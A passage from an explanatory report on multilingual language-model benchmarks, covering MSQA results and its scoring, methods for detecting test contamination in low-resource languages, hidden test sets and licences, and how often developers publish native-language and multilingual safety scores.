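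Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average across all 91 languages, but another model scored higher in 36 of them. Most of these differences were small, and only eight were statistically significant. In most languages, the models ranked in an order similar to their overall ranking. The order differed most in Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe, and Oromo is one of the languages whose data may be faulty. Someone choosing a model for one language can use the average to make a shortlist, but should then compare the shortlisted models' scores in that language.

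Choosing a larger model does not reliably close the gap with English. Romanou and colleagues compared downloadable models of different sizes on questions without local content. The larger models did better, but the comparison found no clear evidence of a smaller difference between their English and original-language scores.

### MSQA

Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses, so *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models for short written answers to 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources such as Japan's parliamentary library, French legal texts and regional forums. Each question has one answer that does not change over time. Each model answered every question five times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the replies contained the accepted answer.

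| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 1.6% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% |

Chen and colleagues rank the models by a score, F, that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

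F = 2 × (correct of all × correct of attempted) / (correct of all + correct of attempted)

Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 64.5% of the questions it attempted, so its F is 2 × (39.5 × 64.5) / (39.5 + 64.5), or 49.0. It ranks seventh of the 21 models on F, although it gave the fewest wrong answers. For someone asking about a legal deadline or a funeral custom, a model that declines to answer rather than give a wrong one may be the better choice.

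Opus 4.7 scored only 11 in Chinese and 17 in Thai, down from 44 and 51 for the previous version, Opus 4.6. Chen and colleagues interpret the low scores as uneven cultural knowledge, but a new version is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge of China and Thailand. It more likely declined to answer most of the questions in those languages, which lowers F almost as much as answering them incorrectly.

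The paper's main claim is that fluent models give a false impression of understanding a culture. The evidence for this is strongest among the weaker models. GLM-5, a Chinese model, scored 53 in English but only 18 in Japanese. But GPT-5.5 scored 59 in English and higher in Korean (62), Russian (65) and French (67). If it mainly lacked knowledge of cultures outside the English-speaking world, English should have been its best language. These comparisons are rough because the questions are not equally hard in every language, but much of MSQA's difficulty seems to come from asking about obscure facts, whatever the culture.

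The way the team built the test also keeps scores down. During construction, it ran the draft questions through GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, a Chinese model. When these models answered a question correctly in more than three runs, reviewers rechecked it and could revise or replace it. This probably lowers scores most for newer models from the same three families. Gemini may have benefited because it was not among the three and also served as the judge. These choices probably don't fully explain its lead, because a Gemini model also came first on INCLUDE-2.0, where a program can check the answers without a judge.

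In a further experiment, the models stated how confident they were. When most of them reported more than 90% confidence, they were right only 20% to 50% of the time, so users can't rely on a model's confidence to spot a wrong answer about local life. Web search added four or five points for GPT-5.2 and a small Doubao model, and nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2. The size of these effects is uncertain because the experiments must have used different questions or conditions from the main test: DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 18.5% in one and 39% in the other.

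All these scores will soon be out of date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's published model descriptions, already includes Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 2026. Newer models may correctly state many of the facts that the tested models missed, or their training data may include the tests.

### When a model has seen the test

Contamination means that test items, or translations of them, were in a model's training data. Suppose a model would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without memorising any answers, but it has memorised the answers to 20 of them. It gets those 20 right and 70% of the other 80, which is 56, so it scores 76 and a reader would think it had improved by six points.

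Public test questions can end up in training data because developers collect text from the web, where people copy and discuss the questions. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training a model on a test in one language can also raise its score on the same test in another. A search of the training data for the exact wording of the Yoruba items would not find this kind of contamination.

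Uppadhyay and colleagues used a method called STAMP to look for contamination in seven downloadable models. They had Qwen 3.5, a large Chinese model, generate nine paraphrases of each test item, then compared each of the seven models' performance on the original wording and on the paraphrases. A model should do about equally well on both unless it has memorised the item, in which case it should do better on the original. The team flagged a model in a given language if a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

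| Test | Released | Content | Model-language pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 2019 | Do two sentences mean the same? | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| MGSM | 2022 | Translated maths problems | 35 of 77 (45.5%) |
| AfriMGSM | May 2024 | The IrokoBench maths problems | 26 of 124 (21.0%) |
| Global MMLU | December 2024 | Mostly translated exam questions | 5 of 292 (1.7%) |
| INCLUDE | November 2024 | Local exam questions | 3 of 308 (1.0%) |
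| MILU | November 2024 | Questions about India in Indian languages | 0 of 77 (0%) |

Age explains much of the native tests' apparent advantage in these figures. Four of the seven models came out by December 2024, within about a month of INCLUDE and MILU, so their developers had almost no chance to train on either. Global MMLU, which is just as new but mostly translated, has a rate nearly as low.

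The low rates are also lower than a clean test should produce. With a 5% threshold, the method should wrongly flag about 15 of INCLUDE's 308 pairs if all of them are clean, but it flagged three. Something may be making the method flag too few pairs. For example, if Qwen's paraphrases are clearer than the original exam questions, models will do better on them even if they have memorised the originals. A rate near zero is therefore weak evidence that a test is clean.

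The release date of a test made from exams can also be misleading, because the questions may have been online for years before anyone collected them. In IndicParam, a November 2025 test in Indian languages, the method flagged three pairs. All three involved models released before the test, so they were either false alarms or signs that the models had seen the questions elsewhere.

### Weaker checks in low-resource languages

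STAMP works only as well as its paraphrasing model writes the language. If Qwen writes clumsy Ewe, the difference between the original and the paraphrase partly reflects that clumsiness, which makes the results noisier and could make a clean model look contaminated. STAMP also hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and the pattern is weaker in languages whose words the software splits into many small fragments.

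Uppadhyay and colleagues tried a second method, a quiz in which the model has to pick the original item from five options. The other four are versions in which GPT-4.1 changed individual words. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In AfriMGSM, models picked the original for 45.7% of the English items but only 15.3% of the items in other languages. The lower score doesn't show that the African versions had not leaked, because the options may have been too similar. In Amharic, GPT-4.1 had changed only about 6% of the text, compared with 48% in the English part of Global MMLU. Even a model that has seen the original can't reliably pick it from five nearly identical options.

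The quiz also has another fault: it evidently measures partly whether a model recognises the test's name. AfriMGSM and MGSM contain the same English problems, so the team gave the models identical items twice and changed only the name of the test in the instructions. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the recognition rate changed by 23 points.

The methods can also give conflicting results. Earlier studies judged all seven models they tested to be contaminated with FLORES, the translation collection, while STAMP flagged 1.2% of pairs. Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend using several methods and checking each one in every language. Few languages have enough qualified speakers for that, so for many languages nobody can say how much of a published score comes from memorization.

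### Keeping some items hidden

Holding back part of the test avoids most of these problems. If a model scores 85% on the public items and 70% on hidden items of the same kind, contamination is the likely reason, and nobody has to write paraphrases. A project needs to draw both sets at random from the same pool, or a difference in difficulty could produce the same gap. *Global PIQA* left more than half of its usable native items out of the official test, so a project of that size could keep some hidden, but a group that struggled to write 100 questions would have too few.

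Keeping a test secret makes its errors harder to find. Outsiders discovered the faults in the Icelandic and Jinghpaw tests because they could read the items. With a hidden test, everyone has to trust the organisers' checks, and a wrong answer key may go uncorrected for years. Publishing a random sample of perhaps 50 items would let other speakers judge the test's quality while the rest stayed hidden.

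Organisers also have to run the hidden test for as long as people want scores, which takes money and time. An easier option is to encrypt the public file and post the password beside it. People can still use the test, but a program that collects web pages won't pick up readable questions by accident. This doesn't stop a developer who wants to cheat.

### Licences and control

*Global PIQA* relies on its terms of use, which forbid training on the test itself or on synthetic data generated from its items. Without the second rule, a developer could ask a model to write thousands of similar questions, train on them, and claim never to have used the originals.

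The licence weakens the ban on training with the test. The organisers released the test under CC BY-SA 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence that lets people copy and adapt a work for any purpose if they give credit and share any adapted versions on the same terms. A company could argue that this includes training, despite the ban in the accompanying note. Even a ban with no loopholes would be hard to enforce, because few developers reveal their training data and the methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a test are unreliable. Honest developers can still see from the ban what the contributors want, and this gives them a reason to filter the test out.

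Other licences try to keep a community in control of its data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, acts as guardian of the language recordings it holds and decides who may use them, under a licence that puts benefit to Māori first. Researchers in South Africa and Kenya drafted the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which can set different terms for users in developing countries and users elsewhere. For example, a local start-up might use a dataset freely while a foreign company has to give something in return.

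Both approaches fit training data better than tests. A company that wants recordings to build a product has a reason to negotiate, but one that needs permission to run a test can choose a different test. The speakers would then lose the main benefit of having written theirs. A sensible compromise is to let anyone run the test and publish scores, but require the community's permission for training, translation or sale. Organisers should settle this before release, while contributors can still withdraw their questions.

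### What developers report

Developers are best placed to act on these scores, but they seldom publish any from natively written tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 downloadable and eight closed. About 35% reported no multilingual test. The most commonly reported tests were INCLUDE, FLORES and MGSM, but each appeared in only four releases. MILU and CulturalBench hardly appeared.

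The team gave each release one point for each of five disclosures, such as naming the languages tested or reporting a check for contamination. Downloadable models averaged 2.5 points and closed models 0.75. Developers reported a contamination check for only three releases, and all three checks used methods designed for English. Cohere was the most open about languages, in its releases of the Aya models.

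Google's recent publications show how much the choice of test matters. The only multilingual test in the results table of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) is MMMLU, OpenAI's translated version of MMLU. Three of the models in that table have also been tested on MSQA.

| Model | MMMLU (translated) | MSQA (native) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.6% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.1% | 48.1% |
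| GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 44.5% |

The models differ by only three points on MMMLU, the translated test, but by 23 points on MSQA. A customer who saw only the MMMLU scores might reasonably choose the cheapest model. MSQA probably exaggerates the difference because of how its makers selected the questions and who judged the answers. But the models score near 90% on MMMLU, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

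Google reported a *Global PIQA* score when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. By August 2026, the results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) had no multilingual test, although the company lists multilingual performance among the areas it evaluated. A customer reading the card would learn how the model does at legal work and web development, but not how it does in Hindi. These documents come from a single developer, and a score may appear elsewhere.

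Companies may have ordinary commercial reasons for this. A results table has limited space, and most buyers look first at coding and office work. An average above 90% no longer stands out, and a separate line for Ekpeye would draw attention to a poor result. The languages with the lowest scores also tend to have the fewest paying customers.

### Safety results without languages

Only four of the 23 releases reported multilingual safety results: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number depends on what counts as a report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has a line for multilingual safety that gives a change of +0.2% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash have similar lines. If the audit included one of these models, Uppadhyay and colleagues must have decided that such a line was not enough to count.

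Google reports that the rate of unsafe replies for Gemini 3.7 Flash is 0.48 percentage points lower than for the previous model. The model card does not list the languages tested or give the rate itself, which could have fallen from 1% to about 0.5%, or from 20% to about 19.5%. A health service in Malawi could not tell from the card whether Google had tested Chichewa.

### Tests that developers commission

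Some developers pay native experts to write tests. OpenAI published results from one such test, IndQA, in November 2025. It has 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The company worked with 261 experts from across India, including journalists, scholars and artists. For each question, an expert wrote a list of points a good answer should contain, and a model grades each reply against the list. This allows longer answers than MSQA does and costs less than paying people to rate every reply, as Samiksha does for its health questions.

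OpenAI tried the draft questions on its own strongest models and kept the ones that most of those models failed. The resulting test shows OpenAI where its models need to improve and leaves room for later ones to score higher. It is much less useful for comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models, because it was built from questions that OpenAI's models tended to fail. OpenAI acknowledged this when it released the results.

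A commissioned test is more likely to influence a model than one that a developer never opens, because the company has paid for it and its staff will see the failures. The experts may also be better paid than volunteers. But the company decides which languages to include, which scores to publish and when to stop using the test, and it could drop an embarrassing result without outsiders knowing. Commissioned tests are a useful addition to independent projects such as Samiksha and *Global PIQA* but a poor replacement for them, because independent projects can publish scores that a developer would rather not.

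### The New Delhi commitments

Governments and companies have begun to treat multilingual evaluation as a policy question. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments came out of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite the commitment titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", which calls for AI systems to work "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases".

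This aim goes further than adding more languages because it includes cultures and actual use, neither of which a translated school exam covers very well. But it is broad enough that a company could claim to meet it with MMMLU and an unexplained line about multilingual safety. Six months after the summit, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash with a results table that had less multilingual testing than the one it published for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the month of the summit.

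A commitment would need to be more specific for outsiders to check it. A developer could promise to report results from at least one natively written test with every major release, giving a score for each language instead of only the average. It could also say whether it had searched its training data for the test items, which only the developer can do properly. This would not require a new benchmark, since *Global PIQA* and INCLUDE-2.0 already cover more than 90 languages each and are free to run.
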